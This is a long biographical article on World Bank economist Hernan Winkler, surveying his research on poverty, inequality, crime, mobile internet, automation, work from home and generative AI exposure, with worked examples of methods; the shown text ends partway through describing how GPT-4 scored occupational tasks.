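# Hernan Winkler, World Bank economist of labor markets, poverty and technology

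## Education, posts and collaborators

Hernan Winkler is an Argentine-American economist at the World Bank, which lends to the governments of developing countries and researches their economies. He studies labor markets, poverty and income inequality, and since 2017 much of his published work has examined how technology affects jobs. Two papers on generative AI (GenAI), which produces text, images, code or other content in response to instructions, brought his work press and official attention. He wrote both with a researcher at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labor agency.

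Most early research on GenAI and employment covered rich countries. Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta (2024) studied Latin America and the Caribbean in *Buffer or Bottleneck?* and estimated that nearly half of the jobs there that GenAI could make more productive are held by people who do not use digital technology at work. William Maloney, the World Bank's chief economist for the region, responded by calling for investment in connectivity and skills (eTrade for all, *Generative AI could transform millions of jobs in Latin America*). Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) took the question worldwide in *Disruption without Dividend?*. According to the ILO, this paper covers 135 countries and is a background study for the *World Development Report 2026*, part of the Bank's main annual series. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn covered it on the day of release in *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative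 artificial intelligence on jobs* (2026). Both papers carry a notice that the opinions in them are the authors' and not those of the publishing institutions.

RePEc, an open catalogue of economics research, lists him as *Hernan Jorge Winkler* and includes World Bank papers under the name "Winkler-Seales" in his entry. He is easy to confuse with Deborah Winkler, another economist at the Bank. CitEc, a citation index that draws on RePEc, lists 17 articles, 68 working papers, two books and 686 citations for him. The working-paper figure is probably too high, since one study often comes out in several series. *Buffer or Bottleneck?*, for example, appeared in the World Bank's series, the ILO's and that of CEDLAS, the Argentine research center where he worked before he joined the Bank.

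### La Plata and Los Angeles

According to the World Bank's *Hernan Winkler* page, he holds a master's degree from the University of La Plata in Argentina and a PhD in economics from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), though the page gives no year for either. The earliest record of his research is in the working papers of CEDLAS, La Plata's center for research on distribution, labor and social issues.

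Winkler's first paper there, *Estructura de edades de la fuerza laboral y distribución del ingreso* (2004), examines what happens to wage inequality in Argentina when young people make up a larger share of the workforce. He found that earnings vary less among young workers than among older ones, so a younger workforce tends to have a more even spread of pay. But members of a large generation also earn less on average, which widens the gap between age groups. The size of a generation affects the pay of its educated members more than that of the rest, and since the educated earn more to begin with, this may reduce inequality.

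Two papers followed in 2005, according to EconPapers' *Details about Hernan Jorge Winkler*. He wrote one alone, on social and economic conditions in Uruguay. The other, written with Francisco Haimovich, compared rural and urban poverty in Argentina using decomposition, a technique that splits a difference between two groups into its sources. An analyst might use it to estimate, for example, how much of the gap between rural and urban poverty would remain if rural households had the same schooling and number of children as urban ones. In 2006 Winkler, Haimovich and Leonardo Gasparini explored why the distribution of income differs across Latin American countries.

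Such comparisons depend on harmonized household surveys. Each country's statistical office has its own way of asking a sample of families about their incomes and jobs. One office may ask about last month's earnings and another about the whole year's, or they may classify occupations differently. To harmonize the surveys, researchers recode the individual answers under common definitions, so that "employed" or "household income" means roughly the same thing in Peru as in Honduras. CEDLAS and the World Bank do this together for Latin America and the Caribbean in a database called SEDLAC.

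Recoding cannot supply answers to questions that were not in the original survey. This was a problem for Winkler's later study of GenAI in Latin America, because SEDLAC lacked the necessary data on who uses a computer at work. Gmyrek and colleagues had to estimate the likelihood from a different survey and assign it to the people in SEDLAC. For the worldwide paper, Gmyrek and colleagues combined four collections of surveys to get detailed occupations for individual workers in 50 countries. One of the four covers Latin American labor forces, and another covers the living standards of households in nine West African countries.

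In 2010 the National Bureau of Economic Research issued a working paper on income inequality and local government that Winkler had written with Leah Platt Boustan, Fernando Ferreira and Eric Zolt. The *Review of Economics and Statistics* published a revised version in 2013. In 2011 he presented a paper of his own on whether homeownership affects people's geographic mobility and how they fare in the labor market.

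### The World Bank and Amazon

The Bank began publishing work under his name in 2012, with studies of falling poverty in Bangladesh, Peru and Thailand and of changes in the income distribution in Pakistan. A book, *Understanding Changes in Poverty*, followed in 2014. These works applied the decomposition methods of his La Plata years to new countries. They don't show when he joined the Bank or which unit he first worked in, because the Bank also publishes work by outsiders and may publish a paper long after it is finished.

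His biographies on the Bank's websites are undated too, but his rank in each suggests their order. The World Bank's *Hernan J Winkler* page is presumably the oldest, since it calls him an "economist" and all the others call him a "senior economist". It lists him in the Office of the Chief Economist for Europe and Central Asia. The Bank's regional chief economist's offices research problems that the countries of their region share. Much of that research goes into a flagship report, a long study on a single theme for governments and the press.

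Winkler was on the core team of one such report, *Diversified Development*, on natural resources in the countries of Eurasia, and of the one planned after it, on the region's aging populations. His papers of 2015 and 2016 also deal with aging. He and several colleagues at the Bank contributed to a report on public finances in aging societies. With Luiz de Mello, Simone Schotte and Erwin Tiongson, he studied how older people's preferences over public spending differ from those of the young, and he and Schotte wrote another paper on older people's attitudes to immigration. He also wrote *Reaping Digital Dividends* (2017), a report on the internet in the region, with Tim Kelly, Aleksandra Liaplina and Shawn Tan. According to the summary in APO's *Hernan Winkler*, the economies of Europe and Central Asia were not taking full advantage of the internet for growth and job creation.

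His next known post was senior economist in the Jobs Group, a World Bank team that works on employment across the Bank's regional and sectoral divisions. The *Hernan Winkler* page on the World Bank's events site is headed "Senior Economist for Human Development", but the text below lists him in the Jobs Group. The two labels probably describe one job, since Human Development is the Bank's broad department for education, health and social protection. The *Hernan Winkler* page of the Economic Research Forum, a research network on the Middle East and North Africa, also lists him in the Jobs Group. It accompanies his column on who can work from home in that region.

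The Jobs Group's own series contains his papers from 2017 to 2021, including jobs diagnostics of Jordan (2019, with Alvaro González), El Salvador (2020, with Nancy Banegas) and the Dominican Republic (2021, with Miriam Montenegro). These are country studies in which the Bank's economists try to find out why an economy doesn't produce enough good jobs and which people miss out on them. In the subtitle of the Salvadoran study, *Understanding Challenges for More and Better Jobs in El Salvador*, "better" refers to the jobs' pay, productivity and the protection that comes with them.

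The El Salvador study is also labeled "An Integrated Approach". In diagnostics of this kind, economists usually combine national accounts (which show the industries where output is growing), household surveys (which show who works and for how much) and data on firms (which show what kinds of businesses are hiring). Any one of these sources can mislead on its own. If a household survey shows that a large share of young people work without a contract, employers may be avoiding the cost of registering them, or too few businesses may be productive enough to offer registered jobs. A government would need stricter inspection or lower payroll charges in the first case and faster-growing firms in the second, but it can't tell which case it faces from the household survey alone.

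Winkler's country work and academic research seem to have influenced each other. Within about a year of the Jordan diagnostic, he released a paper on the internet and gender gaps in that country. A year after the El Salvador diagnostic, he and five co-authors published a study of how deportations from abroad affected Salvadoran firms.

Work without a contract is one form of informal work, a subject that recurs throughout Winkler's career. Economists may call a job informal because it lacks protections that labor law requires, such as pension contributions, or because it belongs to a very small business with low productivity, such as a street stall or a family workshop. Many jobs fit both definitions, but some fit only one, such as the job of a bookkeeper whom a large company pays off the books. Estimates of how many people work informally can therefore differ a good deal depending on the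 definition a study uses.

Informality makes it hard to run social insurance, the pensions and sickness or unemployment benefits that workers earn through contributions. Governments mostly collect these contributions through employers' payrolls, so they miss workers who aren't on one. Winkler, Elizabeth Ruppert Bulmer and Hilma Mote examined how to cover these workers in *Expanding Social Insurance Coverage to Informal Workers* (2017). In 2019 he, Robert Holzmann and David Robalino wrote about the labor market side of notional defined contribution (NDC) pensions. Under this design, the state records what each worker has paid in and sets the pension accordingly, but uses the money to pay current retirees. In theory, workers who can see how much each contribution adds to their pension have more reason to want a registered job.

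At some point Winkler also worked at Amazon as a senior economist. According to the World Bank, he guided business decisions there using causal inference, a set of statistical methods for telling whether one thing caused another. Economists use the same methods to study the effects of a new law or phone network. The biography from his latest post mentions Amazon, but the earlier ones from the chief economist's office and the Jobs Group do not. He probably left the Bank after his time in the Jobs Group and later returned, but short biographies omit things, so the order isn't certain.

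His latest post is senior economist in the Poverty and Equity Global Practice for Latin America and the Caribbean. He held it in July 2024, when the first GenAI paper came out, and still held it in March 2026, when the second did. *The impact of generative AI on jobs in Latin America*, a January 27, 2025 episode of the ILO's The Future of Work Podcast, introduced him as a member of the Bank's Poverty team. The unit's manager is Carlos Rodríguez-Castelán, one of his regular co-authors. According to Rodríguez-Castelán's *CV (Feb 2026)*, the unit works on poverty reduction, inequality, jobs, inclusive growth and the modernization of official statistics.

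In 2024, Winkler contributed to a report on the quality of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean, a new database of green jobs, and an update of the Poverty and Inequality Platform, the public database through which the World Bank releases its poverty estimates.

### Co-authors

Winkler has published a few papers alone, including one on income inequality and political polarization in Europe (2019). Nearly all his other work is joint, so one can seldom tell which ideas or calculations were his. His RePEc author record, under *Hernan Jorge Winkler*, shows who he works with on which topics.

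Winkler and Rodríguez-Castelán have worked together mainly on Mexico. They have studied inequality and violent crime during the country's drug war, the local effects of its exports on poverty and inequality, and the impact of the trade war between the United States and China on its municipalities. They were also part of a team of eight that measured the effect of mobile broadband on household welfare in Nigeria. Luis Felipe López-Calva and Ted Enamorado co-wrote the drug war study, which is López-Calva's only research with Winkler listed in RePEc. The study went through three versions between 2014 and 2016, and the final one, in the *Journal of Development Economics*, has more citations in EconPapers than any of Winkler's other journal articles.

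Emmanuel Vazquez worked with Winkler on the research on Mexican exports and the trade war. They had earlier studied how telecommunications reforms in Europe changed people's working arrangements, and Vazquez later helped build the green jobs database. Sergio Olivieri, who first worked with Winkler on the 2012 poverty decompositions, also helped build the database.

Mariana Viollaz, a consultant in the Bank's Gender Department as of March 2026, wrote the paper on Jordan with Winkler. In 2020 they worked on two studies of which jobs people can do from home, one with Maho Hatayama and the other with a larger group. Viollaz later joined Winkler and Paweł Gmyrek for the worldwide GenAI paper. Gmyrek, a senior researcher in the ILO's Research Department, co-wrote both GenAI papers but none of Winkler's earlier work. Santiago Garganta, the third author of the Latin American GenAI paper, is a senior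 researcher at CEDLAS, which published it in the same working paper series where Winkler's early studies had appeared two decades before.

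## Research on poverty, inequality and jobs

### Why poverty fell

Winkler's early work at the World Bank examined why poverty fell in many developing countries during the 2000s. *Is Labor Income Responsible for Poverty Reduction?* (Azevedo, Inchauste and colleagues, 2013), which he wrote with four co-authors, covered 16 countries where poverty had dropped substantially. It estimated how much higher pay, government benefits, money from relatives abroad and smaller families each contributed. Labor income accounted for more than half of the fall in moderate poverty in ten of the countries and more than 40 percent in another four. Transfers mattered relatively more for extreme poverty.

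The method starts from a formula that holds for any household:

*income per person = adults' share of the household × (share of adults who work × earnings per worker + other income per adult)*

"Other income" includes government benefits, pensions and remittances, the money that migrants send home. The researchers take the first year's survey, replace one part of the formula with its value from the later year, and recalculate the poverty rate. They then replace the next part, and so on until every value comes from the later year. Each part's contribution is the change in the poverty rate when it is replaced.

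In an invented example, a village has ten families and the poverty line is $5 per person per day. Four families are poor in the first year and none are poor in the second. The other six stay well above the line in both years.

| Poor family | Income per person, first year | Change between the years | Income per person, second year | Contribution to the fall in poverty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (four people) | $4 | The one worker's pay rises from $16 to $24 a day | $6 | Earnings: 10 points |
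| B (four people) | $4 | A second adult finds a job at $16 a day, the same pay as the first | $8 | Employment: 10 points |
| C (six people, then four) | $4 | Two children leave home and income stays at $24 a day | $6 | Household size: 10 points |
| D (four people) | $3 | The one worker's pay rises from $12 to $18 a day, and a new benefit adds $6 | $6 | Earnings: 5 points; transfers: 5 points |

For family D, the result depends on the order in which the researchers make the changes. If they raise its pay first, income per person reaches only $4.50 and the family stays poor until they add the benefit, so they credit the benefit with lifting it out of poverty. If they add the benefit first, they credit the pay rise. They therefore average the results over all 24 possible orders of the four parts, a method called the Shapley decomposition after a concept in game theory. This splits the credit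 for family D equally between the pay rise and the benefit. Poverty in the village falls by 40 percentage points, of which earnings and employment together explain 25, or 62.5 percent of the fall.

The example follows the same families over time, but few surveys do. Azevedo, Sanfelice and Nguyen (2012), in *Shapley Decomposition by Components of a Welfare Aggregate*, instead match households by income rank, so that the poorest household in one survey is given values from the poorest in the next. This ignores families that moved up or down the ranking. The paper also describes the method as accounting, not a model of how people behave. If a new pension leads a grandmother to stop working, for example, the decomposition attributes a fall in poverty to the pension and a rise to lower employment, without linking the two.

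Gabriela Inchauste, one of Winkler's co-authors, reported in the World Bank's *Better Jobs Boost Poverty Reduction* that remittances helped reduce poverty in Nepal, Moldova and Honduras, as did public transfers in Latin America, Romania and Thailand. Birth rates had fallen some years earlier, leaving more working-age adults per household, and this explained over 20 percent of the fall in poverty across the sample. The later study *How Poverty Fell* uses a different calculation and reaches a seemingly conflicting conclusion. It compares poverty rates across age groups and argues that, because the rates are similar, changes in the population's age structure cannot account for falling poverty. Winkler's team held income per adult constant and estimated how having fewer dependents would change income per person.

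Inchauste, Winkler and two others also looked more closely at Bangladesh, Peru and Thailand. They asked whether workers earned more because they had more schooling, experience or land, or because each of these paid better than before. Inchauste, Azevedo and colleagues (2012) report in *When Job Earnings Are Behind Poverty Reduction* that both mattered, but that higher real earnings among the poor mattered most. In Thailand, for example, the returns to education and experience rose, though the calculation doesn't explain why. The 16-country study includes only countries that reduced poverty, so it can't show that labor income is what distinguishes them from countries that didn't.

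### Inequality and local government in the United States

With Leah Boustan, Fernando Ferreira and Eric Zolt, Winkler studied how inequality affects public services. Economists have two opposing theories. In the first, rich and poor residents of an unequal town disagree so much about what to fund that the town spends less. In the second, the median voter theory, the voter in the middle of the income range decides. As the rich earn more relative to everyone else, they pay a larger share of local taxes, so a new fire station costs the middle voter less and she is more likely to vote for it.

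In *The Effect of Rising Income Inequality on Taxation and Public Expenditures* (2013), Winkler, Boustan, Ferreira and Zolt tested theories of this effect using data from 3,383 US municipalities and 8,884 school districts between 1970 and 2000. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when every household has the same income, to 100, when one household has all the income. The coefficient rose by 5.5 points in the average municipality.

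Comparing towns directly could mislead, because the spending may cause the inequality. If a town improves its parks and rich families move in, inequality rises. Boustan and colleagues addressed this with an instrumental variable, which is related to the suspected cause and should affect the outcome only through that cause. They took each town's mix of household incomes in 1970 and let each income group grow at its national rate. This predicted the inequality each town would have had if nobody had moved in or out, and they used only the part of the actual change that followed the prediction.

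They found that a 5-point rise in the Gini increased a town's revenue by about $88 per resident in 2000 dollars. They give the same figure for spending, but their spending coefficient implies about $67. These amounts equal roughly a fifth of revenue growth over the period and a sixth of spending growth. The extra money went to services including police and fire protection.

The result is less certain than it appears from these figures. Growing top incomes enlarge the tax base, so a town can collect more without anyone voting for higher taxes. When the researchers adjusted more flexibly for median income, the revenue estimate fell by almost 80 percent and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They concluded that a larger tax base probably explains part of the effect. Still, the estimated effect of rising inequality on total revenue and spending stayed positive in every test,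 so the study is better evidence against the first theory than for the second. Towns that were already very unequal in 1970 did have small declines in revenue per resident over the next few decades, which fits the first theory.

In the school districts, state governments offset most of the effect. An average rise in inequality (3.4 points) raised property tax revenue by $514 per pupil but reduced state transfers by $697, and the effect on total spending was too small to distinguish from zero. Boustan and colleagues caution that higher spending may not mean better services, since much of it pays municipal workers' wages and a town might hire more police only because it has more crime.

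### Inequality and homicide in Mexico

Winkler and three co-authors used the same kind of instrument to study whether inequality increases violent crime. Drug-related homicides in Mexico rose from 2,826 in 2007 to 16,414 in 2011, after the government sent federal troops against the trafficking organizations. *Income Inequality and Violent Crime* (Enamorado, López-Calva and colleagues, 2015), a working paper that preceded the 2016 journal article, examined whether the killings increased more where inequality had grown. The researchers had comparable data on 2,372 municipalities for 1990, 2000, 2005 and 2010. Mexico's census measures income poorly, so they used household surveys to work out how income relates to things like housing, schooling and possessions, then estimated the incomes of census households from those characteristics.

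In a simple comparison, a one-point rise in the Gini index of inequality went with about one fewer drug-related homicide per 100,000 people. Enamorado and colleagues suspected that violence was reducing inequality, because when rich families flee a dangerous town, the people who remain have more similar incomes. The researchers cite an estimate that almost 265,000 people moved between 2005 and 2010 for fear of organized crime.

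To avoid this problem, they predicted each municipality's inequality from its initial income distribution and national income trends, which local killings could not have influenced. This reversed the sign of the result. Between 2006 and 2010, a one-point rise in the Gini led to more than 10 additional drug-related homicides per 100,000 people. They found no effect on other homicides in the full sample, but did find one in urban municipalities. From 1990 to 2010, the effect on all homicides was only about 0.5 per 100,000.

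They argue that crime became both easier and more profitable. As gangs split and spread, more people gained access to the contacts and knowledge that crime requires, and extortion, kidnapping and theft became more lucrative where the rich had grown richer. In the published article, Enamorado, López-Calva and colleagues add that legal jobs had become scarcer and that overstretched police were less likely to catch offenders.

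The instrument prevents violence from distorting the measure of inequality, but it can't rule out a third factor that drives both. Suppose the towns with the largest predicted rise in inequality were also factory towns that lost export orders in the 2008–09 recession. Layoffs there might have helped gangs recruit, and the resulting killings would look like an effect of inequality. The estimate grew when the researchers adjusted for initial inequality, but towns with the same Gini can still have very different industries, which this adjustment doesn't capture.

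The central estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 percent range from close to zero to about 21 additional homicides per point. The estimates are also hard to reconcile with each other. The effect on all homicides is about six per 100,000, less than the effect on drug-related homicides alone, although the periods differ by a year.

The size of the effect is hard to believe for the country as a whole. Inequality fell in 78 percent of municipalities between 2005 and 2010, and the average decline was 3.7 points. At 10 homicides per point, that decline would have prevented about 37 drug-related homicides per 100,000 people, twice Mexico's total homicide rate in 2010. Enamorado and colleagues claim only that violence might have risen even more if inequality had not fallen. Their evidence is more useful for explaining where the killings were concentrated than why they increased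 nationally.

In a 2019 article, Winkler also studied how inequality affected political polarization in European regions between 2002 and 2014. Here too, cause and effect are hard to separate, because polarized governments may change the taxes and benefits that shape the income distribution.

### Labor markets under pressure

*Is Informality Good for Business?*, by Sandra Rozo and Winkler, examines how formal firms fare when large numbers of internally displaced people arrive. RePEc lists it as a 2021 article in the *Journal of Human Resources*. Internally displaced people, who have fled their homes but remain in their own country, often need money immediately and may accept informal work. A registered firm could benefit if wages fall or the newcomers buy its products, but it could also lose customers to unregistered competitors that hire the newcomers for low wages and pay no payroll taxes.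 Researchers can't just compare towns with many and few arrivals, because displaced people may go where business is already good.

In a 2018 article, Siddharth Sharma and Winkler studied temporary contracts and financial crises in Central and Western Europe. Employers can cut costs by letting temporary contracts expire, whereas dismissing permanent employees may require notice and severance pay. Temporary workers are therefore likely to lose their jobs first. But employers may hire sooner in a recovery if they know they can reverse the decision, so the effect of these contracts on employment is less clear over a whole crisis than in its first months.

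In 2018, Winkler, Maurizio Bussolo and Iván Torre studied whether job polarization explains the rise in earnings inequality in Europe. Jobs polarize when employment grows in high-paid and low-paid occupations and shrinks in the middle, as when a company replaces bookkeepers with software and hires both engineers and cleaners. This could make earnings more unequal, but pay also varies a great deal within occupations. Inequality can therefore rise even when the mix of jobs stays the same, for example if the gap between the best-paid and worst-paid engineers grows. A government that attributed such a rise to polarization might retrain people for new occupations without reversing most of the increase in inequality.

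### Recent work on Latin America

The poverty studies judged a job mainly by its pay. In 2024 Winkler, Karen Barreto, Carolina Diaz Bonilla and Diana Sanchez looked beyond pay in *The Quality of Jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean*. Measures based on employment and current earnings would treat a street vendor's job as equal to a salaried clerk's if both earned the same in a good month, even though the clerk may also have a pension, sick leave and some assurance of being paid the next month.

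One way to extend such protection is to enforce the law. María Florencia Pinto, Yulia Valdivia Rivera and Winkler studied whether enforcement reduces informality in Peru. If inspectors visit the firms and districts where they expect violations, places with many inspections will also have many informal workers, and inspection will look useless or even harmful. After a visit, one employer may register its workers, while another may dismiss them because it can't afford the contributions. Informality at the inspected firm falls in both cases, so researchers also need to find out what happened to the people who lost their jobs.

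Winkler's paper *Localized Nearshoring?* examines how the US-China trade war affected Mexican municipalities. Nearshoring means moving production closer to the customer, in this case from China to Mexico to avoid US tariffs on Chinese goods. Much of Winkler's work on inequality, crime and trade compares places within one country, which are easier to compare than whole countries because they share national laws and a currency. But such comparisons show only how some places did relative to others. If a company opens a factory in one Mexican town instead of another, the first town pulls ahead of the second even though Mexico as a whole gains nothing.

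## Research on technology and the tasks people do at work

### Mobile internet in Nigeria and Jordan

Winkler's studies of technology also compare places within one country, since phone towers and robots reach some places years before others. In Nigeria, 3G networks, which are fast enough for ordinary internet use, covered 21 percent of the population in 2010 and 57 percent in 2015. *The Welfare Effects of Mobile Broadband Internet* (Bahia, Castells and colleagues, 2020), a working paper Winkler co-wrote, estimates how much better off households became once they had a signal.

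The team used the position, height and power of towers from three of Nigeria's four largest operators to map where each signal was strong enough to use. They matched this map to the homes of about 4,900 households that interviewers for a national survey visited in three rounds between 2010 and 2016. They then used difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes over time. If consumption grew by 10 percent in villages that gained a signal and by 4 percent in villages that didn't, for instance, they would attribute the extra six percentage points to the signal.

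Households with at least a year of coverage consumed 5.8 percent more than they otherwise would have. Extreme poverty (living on less than $1.90 per person a day) also fell. The paper gives two figures for the drop after one year, 4.3 and 6.9 percentage points, and a figure of 6.8 points after three years. At the $3.20 poverty line, the estimated drop was too small to distinguish from zero. Rural households gained much more than urban ones.

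Mobile operators build first where they expect to earn the most, and those places may be getting richer anyway. So Bahia and colleagues checked whether consumption was already growing faster in places that got their signal later, and found no significant difference. They also looked at households that operators had not targeted but that picked up a signal because of the terrain, and again found gains. The first check is fairly weak because it relies on a single change between two survey rounds. Four of the eight authors worked for the GSMA, the operators' trade association, which has an interest in the result.

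It is less clear how the signal raised consumption. After three years, working-age people in covered areas were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in the labor force and 1.4 percentage points more likely to have a wage job. But consumption had risen after one year, before either change appeared, so work can't be the whole explanation. The team found no effect on the prices of five common foods, and too few Nigerians used mobile money for it to matter much.

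Women accounted for much of the rise in employment, yet households headed by women had no clear gain in consumption, perhaps because most of the women who started working lived in households headed by men. In the journal version, *The welfare effects of mobile broadband internet*, Bahia, Castells and colleagues (2024) attribute a large part of the gain to labor force participation. Vota's blog post about the research, *Mobile Broadband Internet Access is Proven to Reduce Poverty* (2025), gives larger effects than the working paper, including a 10 percent rise in consumption, so the estimates may have increased during revision.

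Mariana Viollaz and Winkler studied whether the internet draws Jordanian women into the labor force, which includes people who have a job and people looking for one. They used a survey that interviewed the same 2,843 women and 2,758 men in 2010 and 2016. Only 18.5 percent of the women were in the labor force in 2010. Comparing households with and without internet could mislead, because families that accept women working may also get internet sooner. So they used an instrumental variable, as in the inequality studies. It combined the distance to the nearest 3G tower with what people in the area had spent on communications in 2010, since a nearby tower should matter most where getting online had been expensive.

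In conference slides for *Does the Internet Reduce Gender Gaps?*, Viollaz and Winkler (2019) reported that women's participation rose by 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in internet adoption, and they found no effect on men. The estimate for women looks too large to apply to the whole country. Internet access among women in the sample rose by 19 points, which at that rate would have raised their participation by about 14 to 16 points, but it rose by only eight. An instrument of this kind measures the effect on households that went online because a tower was near, and these households may have responded more than others.

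Many of the women who joined the labor force did not find work. The slides show a clear rise in unemployment and no clear change in employment. In the published article, *Does the Internet Reduce Gender Gaps?*, Viollaz and Winkler (2022) found that employment rose only among older and better-educated women. Women who were unmarried in 2010 drove the rise in participation, and going online made them less likely to marry and have children. According to the notes to the 2021 online edition, the instrument predicts internet access less well among women over 30, so the findings for this group are less certain.

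Viollaz and Winkler ran a similar analysis for Chile, where women face fewer barriers to work, and found no effect on participation. They took this as a sign that the internet matters more where barriers are high. But the Chilean data cover 2006 to 2009, when most connections ran over fixed telephone lines, so the difference could also come from the type of connection.

### US robots and Mexican workers

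A new technology can also affect workers who never use it. A carmaker in Detroit that buys robots to build engines may stop ordering parts from a factory in Chihuahua, or it may become more productive and order more. Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, examined which effect was larger between 2004 and 2014.

They grouped Mexico's municipalities into about 1,500 local labor markets and calculated how exposed each was to US robots:

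*exposure = the sum, over all industries, of the industry's share of local exports to the US × the increase in US robots per thousand workers in that industry*

Suppose 80 percent of a town's exports to the US are car parts and 20 percent are furniture. If US carmakers add five robots per thousand workers and furniture makers add none, the town's exposure is four. US firms might buy robots because Mexican competitors are doing well, which would confuse cause and effect. To avoid this, Artuc and colleagues used the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe as an instrument. Europe buys less than 5 percent of Mexico's exports, so European firms are unlikely to automate in response to Mexican competition.

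Each additional US robot per thousand workers lowered the growth of a market's exports per worker to the US by 6.7 percent. Exposure rose by about half a robot on average, so the typical loss was about 3.3 percent, in a period when exports per worker more than doubled. In the Brookings commentary *Are robots in Michigan destroying jobs in Chihuahua?*, the team estimated that Mexico's exports would have been about $5 billion higher without US automation. Exports were $295 billion in 2014, and 3.3 percent of that is about $10 billion, so the team may have applied the percentage to the 2004 total or to the growth since then.

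Any national total is also uncertain because the 6.7 percent estimate gives equal weight to a remote village and Mexico City. When Artuc and colleagues gave more weight to places that export more, the effect grew, but it did not hold up once they left out the car industry.

They found no effect of US robots on overall wage employment in Mexico. Manufacturing employment fell slightly in places where robots could easily do the work and rose where they could not. Among places exposed to one robot per thousand workers, those with twice the average share of replaceable jobs lost manufacturing jobs equal to about 0.3 percent of the population. However, the study could easily have missed a small effect on total employment. They calculated that detecting an effect as small as that of Mexico's own robots would take about 1,000 more local labor markets, which is more than Mexico has.

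In Mexico, one more factory robot per thousand workers reduced the share of working-age people in wage jobs by 0.08 percentage points, compared with 0.37 points in an earlier study of the United States. Total employment did not change, because people who lost wage jobs mostly became self-employed, day laborers or unpaid family workers, which the study counts as informal work. Young people and high school graduates bore most of the loss, while college graduates were unaffected.

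In the commentary, the team argued that Mexico might suffer more from failing to adopt new technology than from robots in the United States or Mexico. The study doesn't test this claim, since it doesn't measure what Mexico lost by adopting technology slowly. The same worry is central to the later GenAI research.

### Whether the same job involves the same tasks

Artuc and colleagues needed a score for each occupation to find where robots could most easily replace workers. Economists usually base such scores on task content, the mix of analytical, interpersonal, routine and manual tasks in a job. For example, a bookkeeper does routine work when she copies figures from receipts into a ledger, and analytical and interpersonal work when she advises the owner on whether to borrow. A machine that can copy figures will take over only part of her job.

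Many occupation scores come from descriptions of American jobs. A researcher who applies them to Ghana assumes that a Ghanaian bookkeeper does the same work as an American one, even if the Ghanaian keeps paper records for a market trader and the American runs accounting software for a hospital. This error can affect a whole country's results, because the researcher will attribute every difference between Ghana and the United States to the number of people in each occupation rather than to how they work.

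Skills surveys can test the assumption because they ask workers directly about their jobs. The main one in richer countries is PIAAC, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its questions include whether people use a computer at work and how often they go online there to send email, look up information, make transactions or join video calls. The World Bank's STEP surveys ask about skills and tasks in poorer countries, but only in urban areas. They can show how an office clerk's work differs between Accra and Chicago, but they provide little information on farming, which employs much of the workforce in many poor countries.

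In *From Ghana to America* (2019), Salvatore Lo Bello, Maria Laura Sanchez Puerta and Winkler studied how the skill content of jobs varies with economic development. In the 2024 GenAI paper, Gmyrek and colleagues cite it with two other studies as evidence that the tasks in an occupation tend to change as a country gets richer. These differences are a problem for their estimates, which give an occupation the same GenAI score in Guatemala as in a rich country.

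They can't tell whether the assumption makes exposure in poor countries look too high or too low. According to another study they cite, jobs in richer countries involve more dealing with people, while jobs in poorer countries involve more non-routine manual work. GenAI may be bad at both. If it can't replace personal contact, a score based on rich countries' jobs will be too low for poor countries, where the same occupation involves less contact. If it can't do manual work, the score will be too high. The two errors could partly cancel out.

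### Who can work from home

When the COVID-19 pandemic closed workplaces in 2020, governments wanted to know how many people could keep working from home. Maho Hatayama, Viollaz and Winkler used skills surveys from 53 countries in *Jobs' Amenability to Working from Home* (2020). Daniel Garrote Sanchez and five co-authors, including Viollaz and Winkler, published *Who on Earth Can Work from Home?* as a working paper in 2020 and in the *World Bank Research Observer* in 2021.

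The basic calculation has three steps. Researchers first score each occupation by its tasks. Working at a computer raises the score, while handling goods or serving customers in person lowers it. They next apply the scores to the number of people in each occupation in a country, then lower the result to account for workers without internet access. The example below uses an invented country with 1,000 workers.

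| Occupation | Workers | Share whose tasks allow work from home | Workers whose tasks allow it | Share with internet at home | Workers who could do it in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 200 | 80% | 160 | 60% | 96 |
| Teachers | 100 | 50% | 50 | 70% | 35 |
| Farmers, vendors and builders | 700 | 0% | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 21% | 210 | 40% | 131 |

Judging by their tasks alone, 21 percent of workers could work from home, but only 13.1 percent could do so and also have internet at home. Multiplying 21 percent by the 40 percent of all workers who have internet at home would give 8.4 percent, which is too low because clerks and teachers are more likely to be online than farmers. The 13.1 percent estimate accounts for such differences between occupations, but it assumes that clerks who could work from home are no more likely to have internet than other clerks. They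 probably are, since working from home and having internet both depend on using a computer.

Scores of this kind measure what is technically possible. A clerk with a good connection may still have to come to the office because the manager requires it, or may find it hard to work at home because they share one room with four children.

Winkler has also used occupations to measure green jobs. In 2024 he and four co-authors released *Measuring Green Jobs*, a database for Latin America and other regions. This approach has a similar difficulty, because an electrician may install solar panels in one country and wire coal plants in another.

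Judging by its methods, the GenAI research seems to have grown out of the work-from-home studies. In the 2024 paper, Gmyrek and colleagues also score occupations by their tasks, apply the scores to each country's workers and separate those who have the necessary technology from those who don't. In a footnote, they describe the adjustment for internet access by Garrote Sanchez and his co-authors as a similar exercise.

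The GenAI paper looks at computer use at work, whereas the earlier study looked at internet access. It also predicts each person's computer use from characteristics such as occupation, age, sex and schooling, along with their country's income and internet use. A young accountant and an elderly farmer in the same country therefore get very different probabilities instead of the same national average. This adjustment doesn't address the other problem, that an accountant's tasks may differ between countries. The 2026 paper addresses both problems, and its subtitle lists "the Digital Divide and Task Differences" as the reasons GenAI's effects vary around the world.

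## Studies of generative AI and jobs

### How the 2024 paper sorted occupations

Both of Winkler's GenAI papers measure exposure, the degree to which GenAI could technically perform an occupation's tasks. Exposure is not a forecast of job loss, because an employer may never buy the software, or may buy it and have the same staff do more work.

For *Buffer or Bottleneck?*, Gmyrek and colleagues used exposure scores from a 2023 study by Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond. That study took 3,123 typical tasks, covering 436 occupations, from the international classification of occupations. A program sent each task to GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, and asked it to rate from 0 to 1 how well such a model could do the task. GPT-4 gave no task a 1, which would have meant that the model needed no human help. The researchers reviewed the justification GPT-4 wrote for each score.

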